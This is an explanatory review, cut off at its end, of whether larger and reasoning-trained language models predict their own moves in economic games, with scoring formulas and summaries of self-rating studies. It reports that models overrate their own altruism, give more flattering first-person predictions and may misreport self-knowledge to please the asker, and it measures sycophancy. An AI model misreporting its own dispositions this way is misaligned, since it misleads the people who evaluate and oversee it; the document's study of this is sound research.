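# Do larger models and reasoning models predict their own moves in economic games more accurately?

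## The games, the self-predictions and how agreement is scored

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can play the small games that economists use to study cooperation, generosity and bargaining. An experimenter gives the model the rules, the model replies with a move, and the experimenter can repeat this hundreds of times at little cost. The experimenter can also describe the same game in a separate conversation and ask the model what it would do. The model's answer is its self-prediction, and the moves it makes when playing the game are its observed play. Agreement is the share of cases in which the two match.

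Asking a model what it would do is easier than testing it, and many people already rely on the answers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, describe a class of safety assessments that present models with hypothetical situations and treat their answers as a guide to how they would behave. Such answers would deserve more trust if they became more accurate as models grew, or as developers trained models to reason at length. Economic games are a convenient way to check this, because each move is unambiguous and researchers can repeat the same game until the frequency of each move settles.

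No single experiment seems to collect self-predictions in the main games while varying both model size and reasoning training. Most of the evidence is indirect. Some studies collect general self-descriptions that don't name a move, some record moves without asking for predictions, and some test predictions about arithmetic or coding answers. Agreement between predictions and moves can also be misleading, because it tends to rise whenever a model's play becomes more uniform, even if the model has no information about itself.

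### Five games

The games in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) use stakes of 100 points.

In this prisoner's dilemma, two players start with 100 points each and choose simultaneously. Each can cooperate by giving all 100 to the other, which doubles the gift, or defect by keeping them. If both give, each finishes with 200, and if both keep, each finishes with 100. If only one gives, the giver finishes with nothing and the other player with 300. Keeping earns a player 100 more points whatever the other does, but both players do worse if both keep than if both give.

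The public-goods game extends the same conflict to a group, here of four players. Each player keeps 100 points or puts them into a common project, which doubles the total and splits it evenly among all four. Contributing 100 therefore returns only 50 to the contributor, although the group gains a net 100. If all four contribute, each finishes with 200, but if only three do, the free rider finishes with 250.

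In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers some of 100 points to a responder, who either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with zero. A model can play either role, so it can be asked to predict both the size of its offer and the lowest offer it would accept. In the dictator game, one player decides how much of the 100 points to give, and the other can't refuse. In the trust game, a sender passes some points to a receiver, the amount is multiplied (doubled under the rule above, tripled in many laboratory versions), and the receiver decides how much to send back.

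Other experiments use smaller payoffs with the same structure. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) gave each player 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. When only one player defected, the defector got 5 and the other player got 0. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses the same payoffs as well as several variants, including a harsh one in which the lone defector gets 7. These variants matter for scoring because a model's moves may change from one to the next.

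### Predictions, ratings and intentions

A self-prediction, such as "I would keep the points", names a specific move, so researchers can check it against the move the model makes. No single move can contradict a self-rating such as "I am a generous partner, six out of seven", so researchers can only check whether models with higher ratings also behave more generously. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) built its scenarios directly from questionnaire statements to keep rating and behavior as close as possible, and still found that the ratings predicted behavior poorly. But a model that rates itself inaccurately because it misjudges what counts as generous could still predict its next move correctly.

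An intention stated during play is also different, because the model writes it in the same reply as the move, or shortly before, and earlier text influences what follows. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) compared the sentiment of models' written reasoning in a repeated public-goods game with the amounts they contributed, and only 5 of 72 correlations were negative. This agreement is unsurprising. It shows that the reasoning and the move are consistent within one reply, which is a much weaker result than an accurate forecast made in a separate conversation.

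Economists' older terms "stated preferences" and "revealed preferences" cover part of this distinction. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies them to language models, using "stated" for the principles a model gives in answer to general prompts and "revealed" for the pattern of its decisions in concrete scenarios. A self-prediction fits neither definition well, because it concerns a concrete scenario but is still an answer to a question, not a decision.

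Researchers disagree about how to interpret that answer. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young distinguish a direct and an indirect interpretation. On the direct one, the description of a situation puts the model into much the same internal state as the situation itself, so the answer is a sample of its behavior. On the indirect one, the model treats the question as hypothetical and forecasts what it would do. A forecast is useful only if the model has reliable information about its own behavior and reports it faithfully. They doubt that models meet either condition. The text used to train a model contains no record of that model's behavior, since the model does not exist yet, and later training does little to reward accurate self-prediction. Models may also misreport what they know, either to flatter the person asking or to give the answer that sounds best.

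They mainly criticize generalizing from short questions to AI agents that use tools over many steps. One-shot economic games require a much smaller generalization, because the prompts that Li and Shirado used are also short descriptions that end in a choice between Option A and Option B. The questions "which do you choose?" and "which would you choose?" differ by only a word. Economic games are therefore an easy case for self-prediction. High agreement between predictions and choices would be weak evidence that models can predict their behavior as agents, but low agreement would be fairly strong evidence that they can't.

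Small differences in wording can also spoil the comparison between a model's prediction and its play. When Bin Tareaf reversed the order of the dilemma's two actions without changing any words or payoffs, Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points. If the prediction question had used one order and the game the other, the mismatch would have looked like a failure of self-knowledge. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) cites other work in which option order, elicitation method and reasoning settings all changed models' choices. An experimenter therefore has to match the two prompts closely or try several wordings of each.

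### Scale, reasoning training, thinking mode and temperature

Scale means the number of parameters in a model, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Developers usually release a family of models in several sizes and train them in broadly similar ways. Alibaba's Qwen3 family, for example, includes models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

Comparing model sizes across generations is risky because training data and methods change along with size, and the comparison can't separate their effects. In Bin Tareaf's results for the repeated dilemma, Qwen1.5-7B, an older model with 7 billion parameters, cooperated in 7% of rounds, and the newer Qwen3-32B in 95%. This difference may not come from size, since Qwen2.5-7B, which is as small as Qwen1.5-7B but one generation newer, cooperated in every round. Within Qwen3, the rates from the smallest model to the largest were 0%, 100%, 85% and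 95%, which is not a smooth trend.

Reasoning training is reinforcement learning that rewards a model for reaching good final answers after long written reasoning. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are early examples of models trained this way. The ideal comparison would test the same model before and after this training, but outsiders rarely have access to both versions. Li and Shirado instead paired each reasoning model with an ordinary model from the same company, such as o1 with GPT-4o. They assumed from the close release dates that the models in each pair shared training data and algorithms, which is reasonable but unconfirmed.

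Some models have a thinking mode that can be switched on to make them reason in writing before they answer, or off to make them answer at once. Switching it leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so it isolates the effect of reasoning at the moment of the answer. It cannot show the effect of reasoning training, because both settings come after that training. A model without the switch may also reason if the prompt tells it to go step by step. In Bin Tareaf's experiment, such an instruction lowered Qwen3-8B's cooperation by 99 points, close to a complete reversal. So if a model reasons only when it predicts or only when it plays, it may in effect be predicting the moves of a different player.

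Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is. The model gives every candidate for the next word a score z, and the program running the model picks each candidate with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. At a temperature of 0, it always picks the candidate with the highest score. Suppose one word settles the move and the model cooperates 60% of the time at temperature 1, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Changing the temperature raises those odds to the power 1/T. The same model would cooperate 64% of the time at 0.7, Bin Tareaf's setting, 79% at 0.3 and always at 0, so its moves become easier to predict as the temperature falls.

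Turning thinking on can also change the temperature. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, note that Anthropic's and OpenAI's reasoning models run at temperature 1 when thinking is on, even if the experimenter asked for 0. Differences between results with thinking on and off may therefore be partly due to more random play when thinking is on.

### What agreement measures when play is partly random

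Let p be the probability that a model cooperates in a given game with a given wording. A constant guess, which always names the model's more common move, is right max(p, 1 − p) of the time. No prediction made in advance can do better in a single game, because a forecaster who predicts cooperation a fraction r of the time is right rp + (1 − r)(1 − p) of the time. This is linear in r, so it is highest at r = 0 or r = 1.

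A model might instead predict by self-simulation, working through the game as if playing it and reporting the result. In a one-shot game this amounts to playing once more, so the prediction and the observed move are independent draws from the same distribution. If the model cooperates with probability p, both are cooperation with probability p² and both defection with probability (1 − p)², so they match with probability p² + (1 − p)².

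If a model cooperates 60% of the time, the constant guess is right 60% of the time and the replay matches in 0.36 + 0.16 = 52% of cases. For a model that cooperates 3% of the time, those figures rise to 97% and 94.2%. The second model therefore appears to predict itself far better than the first, whichever method the models use. But a model needs to know only which move it makes more often to use the constant guess, and it needs no self-knowledge to use the replay.

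The replay simulates the model perfectly, but it scores lower than the constant guess whenever play is partly random and one move is more common. If the more common move has probability m, the gap is (2m − 1)(1 − m), which peaks at 12.5 points when m = 0.75. Asking for a single move therefore penalizes a model that simulates itself faithfully. Asking several times and taking the majority answer reduces the problem.

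Asking for a probability is better still. Suppose the model forecasts that it will cooperate with probability q, and score the observed move X as 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection. The expected squared error is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only (q − p)² depends on the forecast. The remainder, p(1 − p), is a noise floor that is present even with a perfect forecast. It is 0.24 for the model that cooperates 60% of the time and 0.029 for the one that cooperates 3% of the time, a difference large enough to reverse a ranking. If the second model forecasts 33%, its expected error is 0.09 + 0.029, or about 0.12, which is half the error of the first model with a perfect forecast. Comparing the forecast with the frequency over many plays fixes this. With n plays the noise floor falls to p(1 − p)/n, so over 100 plays the first model's expected error is 0.0024 and the second's is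 about 0.09.

Real models often make the same move nearly every time they play the same game. Li and Shirado ran the one-shot dilemma 100 times with each of eight models. They did not collect self-predictions, but the formulas give the agreement that each way of predicting would have produced if the observed frequencies were the true ones.

| Model in Li and Shirado's dilemma | Cooperated, out of 100 | Constant guess right | Replay matches | Noise floor |
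|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 95% | 90.5% | 0.048 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 16 | 84% | 73.1% | 0.134 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | 96% | 92.3% | 0.038 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 3 | 97% | 94.2% | 0.029 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | 97% | 94.2% | 0.029 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 96 | 96% | 92.3% | 0.038 |

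A constant guess would have been right at least 84% of the time for every model, so 90% agreement in this game would be unimpressive. The direction of the bias also varies across model pairs. Reasoning made play slightly more uniform in the Gemini and DeepSeek pairs, slightly less uniform in Claude, and clearly less uniform in the OpenAI pair, where the constant guess's accuracy dropped by 11 points. If o1 were worse than GPT-4o at predicting its own moves by about that much, the difference would not be evidence about self-knowledge either.

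Small models can be just as uniform. In Bin Tareaf's repeated dilemma, six of the twelve models had cooperation rates that round to exactly 0 or 1, with no spread across runs. All six had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the one reasoning-trained model in the group was not among them.

Predictions of amounts have the same problem. Suppose a model in the ultimatum game offers 30, 40, 50 or 60 points equally often and predicts, "I would offer 50." The prediction misses by 20, 10, 0 and 10 points, an average of 10, and no other single number would do better. Using a replay of the game as the prediction would miss by 12.5 points on average. If the model always offered 50, the same prediction would miss by 0, and the only reason for the lower error would be that the offers don't vary.

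In Li and Shirado's dictator game, GPT-4o gave exactly half in 99 of 100 trials, and the standard deviation of its gifts was 4 points, compared with about 18 for o1. The spread also grew with reasoning in the Gemini pair, but it barely changed in the DeepSeek pair and shrank in Claude. Reasoning training evidently does not generally make amounts easier to predict.

### Skill and its limits

The usual correction subtracts the agreement of a constant guess fitted to the same model's play, and the difference is the model's skill. A benchmark by Zeng and colleagues scores self-prediction on this principle, because a model whose answer changes in only 5% of cases could otherwise score 0.95 by always predicting no change. For amounts and probabilities, the constant guess is the model's average, and skill is the reduction in error relative to that guess.

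Skill removes the advantage of uniform play, but the more uniform a model's play is, the lower its maximum skill. If a model defects in nine of ten different games and cooperates in the tenth, always guessing "defect" predicts nine moves correctly. Perfect self-prediction gets all ten, so the model's skill can be at most 0.10. For a model that cooperates in five games and defects in five, the maximum is 0.50. If both models score 0.04, the first has reached 40% of its maximum and the second 8%. Low skill is therefore very weak evidence of poor self-prediction in a model that nearly always defects.

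Dividing by the available room is an obvious next step, and economists have a measure that does it. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, define the completeness of a theory as

(error of a naive rule − error of the theory) / (error of a naive rule − lowest achievable error).

They devised this measure for theories of human behavior, where raw accuracy is misleading for the same reason. An accuracy of 55% is excellent for predicting stock movements but terrible for predicting the movements of planets. One leading theory of how people value lotteries was 95% complete even though its errors seemed large, because people's valuations contain a lot of noise that no theory could predict from the lottery alone.

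When a model nearly always makes the same move, there is little room for skill in predicting its moves, so a single prediction can change completeness substantially. If the model cooperates in 10 of 100 games, getting one more prediction right or wrong changes completeness by 10 percentage points, compared with 2 points if it cooperates in 50. A cautious experimenter would report the room for skill alongside completeness and avoid ranking models that have very little room.

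How far a model can beat the constant guess depends on where the variation in its moves comes from. If it plays one game 100 times and cooperates in 60 runs, nothing in the prompt distinguishes those runs from the other 40, so no prediction can beat always guessing that it cooperates. If it cooperates in some games and defects in others because the payoffs differ, it can beat the constant guess by predicting how it responds to the payoffs.

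For probability forecasts the split is exact. Let pᵢ be the chance of cooperation in game i and p̄ the average over all games, each weighted equally. Then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ.

The left side is the expected error of a forecaster who always predicts p̄. The average on the right is the expected error of a forecaster who knows every pᵢ, and the variance between games is the most that this knowledge can reduce the error. Suppose two models both cooperate half the time overall. The first cooperates at random half the time in every game, so the expected error is 0.25 even for a forecaster who knows every pᵢ. The second cooperates 90% of the time in half the games and 10% of the time in the rest. Knowing this pattern removes 0.16 of the 0.25 error and leaves 0.09 of noise. A forecaster who knew it would predict 90% of single moves correctly, compared with 50%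 for a constant guess.

Bin Tareaf's ultimatum experiment shows this contrast. He gave responders a fixed list of nine offers between 10 and 50 points, in a version of the game where rejecting paid a guaranteed 40. R1-Distill, the one reasoning-trained model, rejected nearly every offer below 40 and accepted the rest. "I would reject" is right for about two thirds of its decisions and "I would reject anything under 40" is right for 98%, so a self-prediction can gain roughly 0.3 in skill. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, so "I would accept" is always right and no skill is possible. R1-Distill is therefore more informative to test, because a constant guess predicts it less well.

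The experimenter's choice of games also affects how much room a model has to show skill. Fudenberg and colleagues show that the completeness of the same theory changes with the set of experiments used to evaluate it. A battery of near-identical dilemmas would give almost every model a skill near zero. A battery with harsh and mild payoffs, plus some games in which cooperation is plainly the better move, would give a model that responds to payoffs some variation in its own moves to predict. Each game then needs enough repetitions to estimate its own pᵢ, which multiplies the number of runs. Two models can be compared only on the same battery, and even then the room to show skill will differ between them.

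Skill gives a model no credit for knowing which of its moves is more common, because the constant guess already assumes that knowledge. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96 of Li and Shirado's 100 dilemmas and its reasoning counterpart in 3. If the reasoning model predicts defection every time, it is right in 97% of cases but its skill is zero, even though it has avoided describing itself as its predecessor. If it predicts cooperation every time, it is right in 3% of cases and its skill is −0.94. For a player that almost always makes the same move, a score of zero can therefore accompany accurate self-prediction, while a strongly negative score means the model mostly predicted the wrong move, so agreement and skill are best read together. A positive score doesn't establish whether the model has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an equally capable outside observer of its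 behavior would lack.

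## Models' ratings of their own altruism and other traits, compared with their choices

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) compared how altruistic 24 models rated themselves with how often they picked the altruistic option when they had to choose. The models didn't predict specific moves, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about whether they can predict their play. But the models came from nine companies, ranged from small open ones to the flagships of late 2025, and included several reasoning models, so the dataset allows a first look at both size and reasoning.

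For the self-rating, each model rated its agreement with 15 statements on a scale from 1 to 7, such as that helping others is a guiding principle behind its responses, or that it often suggests donating spare money to charity. Andric reversed the scores for three statements that describe a less altruistic attitude, averaged all 15, and rescaled the result so that 1 became 0% and 7 became 100%. The average across models was 5.65, or 77.5%.

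To test the models' choices, Andric wrote 17 scenarios, each with one self-focused and one other-focused option. A friend with $100 can keep it all or donate it all, and someone with a free Saturday can relax or help a neighbor move. One scenario is a dictator game in which the player can keep only all or half of $10. Andric ran each scenario three times at a temperature of 0.1, shuffled the options and asked for a single-letter answer. The models chose altruistically 65.6% of the time, ranging from 47.9% for Mistral Nemo to 85.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

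Andric defines the calibration gap as a model's self-rating minus its rate of altruistic choices. The gap averaged 11.9 points, and 18 of the 24 models rated themselves more than 5 points above their choice rate. Models with higher self-ratings chose altruistically somewhat more often, but the correlation was only 0.36 (p = 0.08, 95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.66). If the true correlation is 0.36, a study of 24 models would have only about a 40% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% threshold. An 80% chance would require about 58 models.

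The ratings also predict the models' choices poorly. On average, a model's rating differs from its choice rate by 13.7 points, while guessing 65.6% for every model would be off by 6.9 points. The ratings are 11.9 points too high on average, but lowering them all by that amount still leaves an error of 8.6 points, more than the constant guess.

### Size and reasoning among the 24 models

Andric's figures include six pairs from the same family or product line.

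| Family | Smaller or cheaper model | Gap (points) | Larger model | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | −17.3 | 70B | +18.0 |
| gpt-oss | 20B | +4.6 | 120B | +8.7 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | +8.2 | GPT-4o | +2.1 |
| Mistral | Nemo | +30.6 | Large | +19.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 | Flash-Lite | +20.8 | Pro | +9.9 |
| Grok 4 | Grok 4 Fast | +33.0 | Grok 4 | +5.4 |

The larger model has the smaller absolute gap in four of the six pairs. This is weak evidence, since six coin tosses give at least four heads 34% of the time. In the two pairs whose model names include parameter counts, the larger model has a slightly larger gap. The Gemini pair doesn't isolate the effect of size, because Gemini 2.5 Pro always reasons before it answers and Flash-Lite by default does not.

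The two Llama models chose altruistically 62.5% and 64.6% of the time, a difference of about one choice, but the 8B model rated its own altruism at 45% and the 70B model at 83%. The larger model was no more accurate, since it overrated itself by about as much as the smaller one underrated itself.

The pattern is clearer for reasoning, though it rests on very few models. Six of the 24 normally reason before every answer: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5-mini, Grok 4 and the two gpt-oss models. The gaps between their self-ratings and their choices range from 4.1 to 9.9 points and average 6.2. The 13 ordinary models, which had no reasoning training, have an average gap of 16.3 points, ignoring the sign. The two groups chose altruistically about equally often (64% and 66%), but the reasoning models rated themselves lower, at 71% compared with 79%. Ranking the six reasoning models by self-rating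 also gives the same order as ranking them by how often they chose altruistically. The correlation between the two measures is 0.97 for these six models and 0.22 for the 13 ordinary ones.

This result is less striking than a predicted one would be, because the six models were grouped after the fact and come from only three companies. Adding the remaining five models, which can reason or not depending on their settings, lowers the correlation to 0.57, mainly because of Grok 4 Fast, which has the largest gap of all. Individual comparisons can also show the opposite pattern. For example, GPT-4o has a slightly smaller gap (+2.1) than the reasoning model GPT-5-mini (+4.1).

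Some of the reasoning models' answers also seem to be missing. Most of the choice rates are consistent with 48 choices per model instead of the planned 51, but the 48.4% for gpt-oss-120b is consistent with 15 out of 31. Even with 48 choices, changing one scenario's answer in all three repeats would move a model's rate by about 6 points, more than the 5-point margin within which Andric counts a model as well calibrated. The pattern is worth testing on new models, but it can't support a conclusion yet.

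### What the altruism gap measures

The size of the gap depends on an arbitrary conversion of 7-point ratings into percentages. A self-rating of 5.65 out of 7 isn't a prediction that the model will choose altruistically 77.5% of the time. A model could agree with every statement about generosity and still advise a friend not to give away all of a $100 windfall. Scenarios with larger sacrifices would presumably lower the choice rate and widen the gap, even if the models' self-knowledge were no worse. The correlation is more informative because it doesn't depend on the conversion.

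A model can also score high on the questionnaire by agreeing with everything. If it marked 7 for every statement, including the three reversed ones, it would score 80%, close to the actual average. Andric lists this tendency to agree as one possible explanation of the gap. Another is that training rewards models for expressing generous values but not for acting on them. He can't separate the two explanations with his data.

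A pilot version of the choice task offered a third, balanced option, and every model chose it every time. Removing it created the variation Andric needed, but the models could no longer choose the option they preferred.

Andric framed the scenarios as advice to a friend because models hedge less that way. He acknowledges that this measures whether a model recommends altruism to others, not whether it would act altruistically itself. Many of the questionnaire's statements also concern advice, so the questionnaire and the scenarios match better than they first seem to. But neither closely resembles a game in which a model decides how many of its own points to give away.

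The single-letter answers leave an ordinary model no room to reason, while a reasoning model can still reason before it writes the letter. If reasoning models' choices fit their ratings better, the cause could therefore be this extra reasoning rather than better self-knowledge.

### Broad traits and specific intentions

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared small and large models on a wider range of behavior. The six small models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The large ones were four open models with 70 to 405 billion parameters, plus Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. None was a reasoning model. Each model answered a standard questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness, and another on self-regulation. The researchers then measured risk-taking in a card game, social bias, two aspects of honesty about confidence,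 and sycophancy, meaning how often a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed.

They repeated everything with different system prompts and temperatures. Within each model, they checked whether higher trait scores went with the behavior that psychologists would expect from a person with that trait. Chance alone would give a match half the time. The smaller Llama and Qwen models matched in 43–50% of cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 64%, GPT-4o in 68% and Qwen3-235B in 82%. The apparent effect of size could be due to chance. Only the Qwen3-235B result was statistically distinguishable from chance, and testing 12 models would produce at least one such false positive about half the time even if no model truly differed from chance.

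The score also measures resemblance to people, which is different from self-knowledge. If a model takes fewer risks whenever it rates itself as more extraverted, its rating predicts its behavior well, but this pattern counts as a mismatch because extraverted people tend to take more risks. Larger models might score higher simply because their ratings and behavior both imitate people more closely.

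When Han and colleagues also told models to adopt an agreeable personality, the models rated themselves as much more agreeable, but their sycophancy barely changed. A prompt can evidently change how a model describes itself without much effect on the behavior that the description should predict.

Much of the same team then tested whether broad traits were the problem, since these predict specific behavior poorly even in people. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models the Big Five questionnaire and a second one based on the theory of planned behavior, which concerns attitudes and intentions toward a particular action. In the second, for example, models rate whether they intend to flip cards carefully in a specific card game, rather than whether they are cautious in general. These answers are closer to self-predictions, though they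 are still ratings.

When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the specific questions predicted the models' behavior about as well as they predict people's. Their average correlation with behavior was 0.40, excluding the implicit bias test, which measures automatic associations that intentions may not control. The Big Five traits barely predicted behavior on the same tasks, with correlations of at most 0.07.

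A model's questionnaire answers can match its behavior in the same conversation for two reasons. Training may have given the model a stable tendency that shapes both what it says and what it does, which the researchers call common-cause coupling. In that case, the match should remain when the questionnaire and the task are in separate conversations. Alternatively, in context priming, the model's stated intention is still in the prompt when it acts, and the model continues in line with what it has written. The statement then helps produce the behavior it seems to predict, so the match should disappear when the conversations are separate.

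The researchers therefore ran both versions and compared them. The last column below shows how well a model's behavior in one version predicted its behavior in the other under the same settings.

| Task | Correlation with stated attitude or intention, same conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of behavior between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | +0.67 | +0.53 | +0.45 |
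| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | +0.98 |

For sycophancy, the match between stated intentions and behavior disappeared completely. The models' stated intentions were fairly similar in the two versions (a correlation of 0.59), so the change came from their behavior. In Qwen3-235B, removing the questionnaire from the prompt nearly reversed the pattern of behavior, with a correlation of −0.96 between the two versions. For honesty, most of the match remained, which suggests that intentions and behavior have a common cause.

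On implicit bias, models that stated a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes produced more stereotyped associations, and they did so just as reliably in separate conversations. A common cause could link self-reports to behavior consistently even when taking the self-reports at face value gives the wrong prediction.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B were the only two of the 11 models that kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations. Haiku's correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.65, and Llama's rose from 0.38 to 0.66. Qwen3-235B's fell from 0.72 to −0.14, although it was the only model that clearly beat chance in *The Personality Illusion*. Haiku is the smallest current Claude line, so these results are no evidence that larger models do better. Kocielnik and colleagues did not vary reasoning.

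The same problem can arise in economic games, and *Alignment Revisited* recommends starting a new conversation for every prompt to avoid it. The paper compared general principles with concrete choices and found that the probability of following a given principle shifted by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. In scenarios about reciprocity, the category closest to cooperation games, the shifts were 62 and 29 points.

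### Advice, values and gambles

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* avoids some of the weaknesses of Andric's design. It matches scenarios to statements, lets models answer in up to two sentences instead of a single letter, and samples 20 answers to each of about 2,260 scenarios. The researchers also asked ten people which action was preferable in each scenario, so the models' choice rates can be compared with human judgments.

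All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time in scenarios that divided human raters. Across the full set of scenarios, people preferred the impulsive action about 42% of the time. In one scenario, a user had five minutes to book a discounted trip to Iceland and hadn't checked their savings or work schedule. Grok 4 advised booking it, while all ten human raters preferred to wait.

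Randomness can't explain the poor match between ratings and recommendations. Even when people were evenly split, a model's 20 answers to the same scenario agreed with one another more than 91% of the time on average. A model could therefore have predicted itself very well by giving its usual recommendation in each scenario, but the ratings didn't show that models could do this. Sometimes the statements that a model endorsed more strongly even had lower behavior scores.

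Larger models were evidently better at giving the advice that people favor, but the study found no corresponding improvement in how well they describe their own advice. In scenarios where at least 80% of the raters agreed, models with fewer than 25 billion parameters often matched people little better than chance. Models with at least 120 billion parameters and closed commercial models had match rates in the low to mid 80s (percent), even when fewer than 90% of the raters agreed.

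Models that state more coherent preferences don't necessarily know themselves better, because a model can state one coherent set of preferences and act on another. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites earlier work in which more capable models stated stronger and more coherent preferences. The study itself made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, and it found similar preferences over questions and occupational tasks in all of them. When models are this similar, a description of AI models in general may predict any one model's choices fairly well.

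Blandfort (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found a similar result when he asked models to predict their own rates of behavior in nine evaluations. The predictions correlated at only 0.04 with the actual rates. The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items, but it was 0.28 when they were asked the same question about capable AI agents in general. Asking in the first person mainly made the answers more flattering, which fits the inflated ratings in Andric's data. Seeing the specific situation seems to improve the predictions, but the improvement may come from general knowledge about AI assistants.

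The clearest upward trend with parameter count comes from a test of whether models make consistent moral choices. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) used 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas, each with two possible actions. Models chose once without any mention of the values at stake and once with the values behind each action spelled out. In the Llama 3 and Qwen2 families, models with more parameters generally kept the same choice more often. But none of the models had more than 10 billion parameters, and the test requires no self-knowledge, since it measures whether choices stay the same when the prompt includes extra information.

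A 2026 experiment on gambles tested Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 at their lowest and highest reasoning settings. The models chose between a likely small payoff and an unlikely large one and, in separate conversations, named a selling price for each gamble. Choices and prices conflicted 48.4% of the time at the lowest settings and 30.7% at the highest. All four models became more consistent, but even at the highest settings they often chose the safer gamble and put a higher price on the riskier one, a pattern that psychologists found in people in the 1970s.

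More uniform answers could account for much of that improvement. Let c be the share of choices that favor the safer gamble and v the share of price comparisons that rank it higher. Independent answers then conflict with probability

c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v.

When c and v differ, the conflict rate is at least |c − v|, however the choices and price comparisons are paired. Any conflict above that minimum comes from randomness, and it disappears if either the choices or the price comparisons always come out the same way. At high reasoning settings, the unavoidable part fell from 34.2% to 27.1% (7.1 points), and the random part fell from 14.2% to 3.6% (10.6 points). About 60% of the improvement was therefore in the random part, which more uniform answers would remove by themselves.

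## Forecasts and stated intentions in repeated games, and the moves that followed

Few experiments have a model name its next move in an economic game and then play that game. The closest is *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025), in which three models forecast how much money they would send to a partner in a trust game and then chose how much to send.

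The researchers tested Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Google's Gemma 2 with 27 billion. None of these is a reasoning model. Each model played as personas with a set age, education, politics and personality, because the researchers wanted to know whether language models can stand in for people in behavioral studies. The models were therefore predicting how they would play a character, which may be easier or harder than predicting their ordinary play.

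### Forecasts in the trust game

Each game lasted six rounds. In every round the model received a fresh $10 and chose how many dollars to send, and the partner received three times that amount. The partner always returned a fixed sum of $1, $3 or $5, depending on the version, or everything it had if that was less. This left the model's own moves as the only source of uncertainty, and those hardly vary at the temperature of 0.05 that the researchers used. For example, if a single word settled the amount, a model that preferred $3 to $0 by 60 to 40 at temperature 1 would choose $3 by odds of more than 3,000 to 1 at 0.05. The noise floor was therefore close to zero, and a model that knew its own play could have forecast it almost perfectly.

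For the forecast, a prompt described the persona, the partner and the round, and asked how much the model would send in that round and why. For the play, a separate prompt gave the persona, the round and the results of earlier rounds, and asked for a thought followed by an action. If ŝᵣ is the forecast for round r and sᵣ the amount sent, the score over R rounds is the mean absolute error:

MAE = (|ŝ₁ − s₁| + |ŝ₂ − s₂| + … + |ŝ_R − s_R|) / R.

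An error of 2 means that the forecasts missed by $2 on average.

The paper prints one persona's forecasts in full. Playing a conscientious 25-year-old from Arkansas, the model forecast transfers of $0, $3, $3, $0, $0 and $0 to the partner who returns $1, and the same amounts to the partner who returns $5. For the partner who returns $3, it forecast $3 in each of the first four rounds and nothing in the last two. Most of these transfers are not the most profitable. Sending $2 to the $5 partner would bring back $5 every time, and sending $1 to the $3 partner would bring back $3. Some explanations also contradict themselves. For round 4 against the $5 partner, the model mentions both that the partner has always returned $5 and that no money has come back yet.

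These explanations read like fresh decisions rather than reports of a known habit, so the models may have made their forecasts by simulating their own play. This method is reliable only if the forecast prompt and the play prompt lead to the same decision, and the two prompts differ in several ways. The forecast prompt describes the partner's rule, while the play prompt seems to leave the model to infer it from earlier rounds. Only the forecast prompt includes an instruction to consider the number of rounds, which may encourage the model to predict a cautious ending.

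For most combinations of model and partner, the error grew almost steadily as forecasts extended from one round ahead to six. Mannekote and colleagues suggest that uncertainty accumulates as a model predicts further ahead. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception, with error that stayed flat or fell slightly against the $3 and $5 partners.

Distance may not be the cause, however. According to the paper, the model forecast each round just before playing it. If so, round 6 was no further away than round 1 and only had a longer history behind it. A single wrong expectation could also make the error rise. If the model had sent the $3 partner $3 in every round, the forecasts above would have been exactly right for four rounds and $3 off in the last two, for a mean absolute error of $1. The error would have risen because the model was wrong about how it ends the game, not necessarily because it had become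 less certain.

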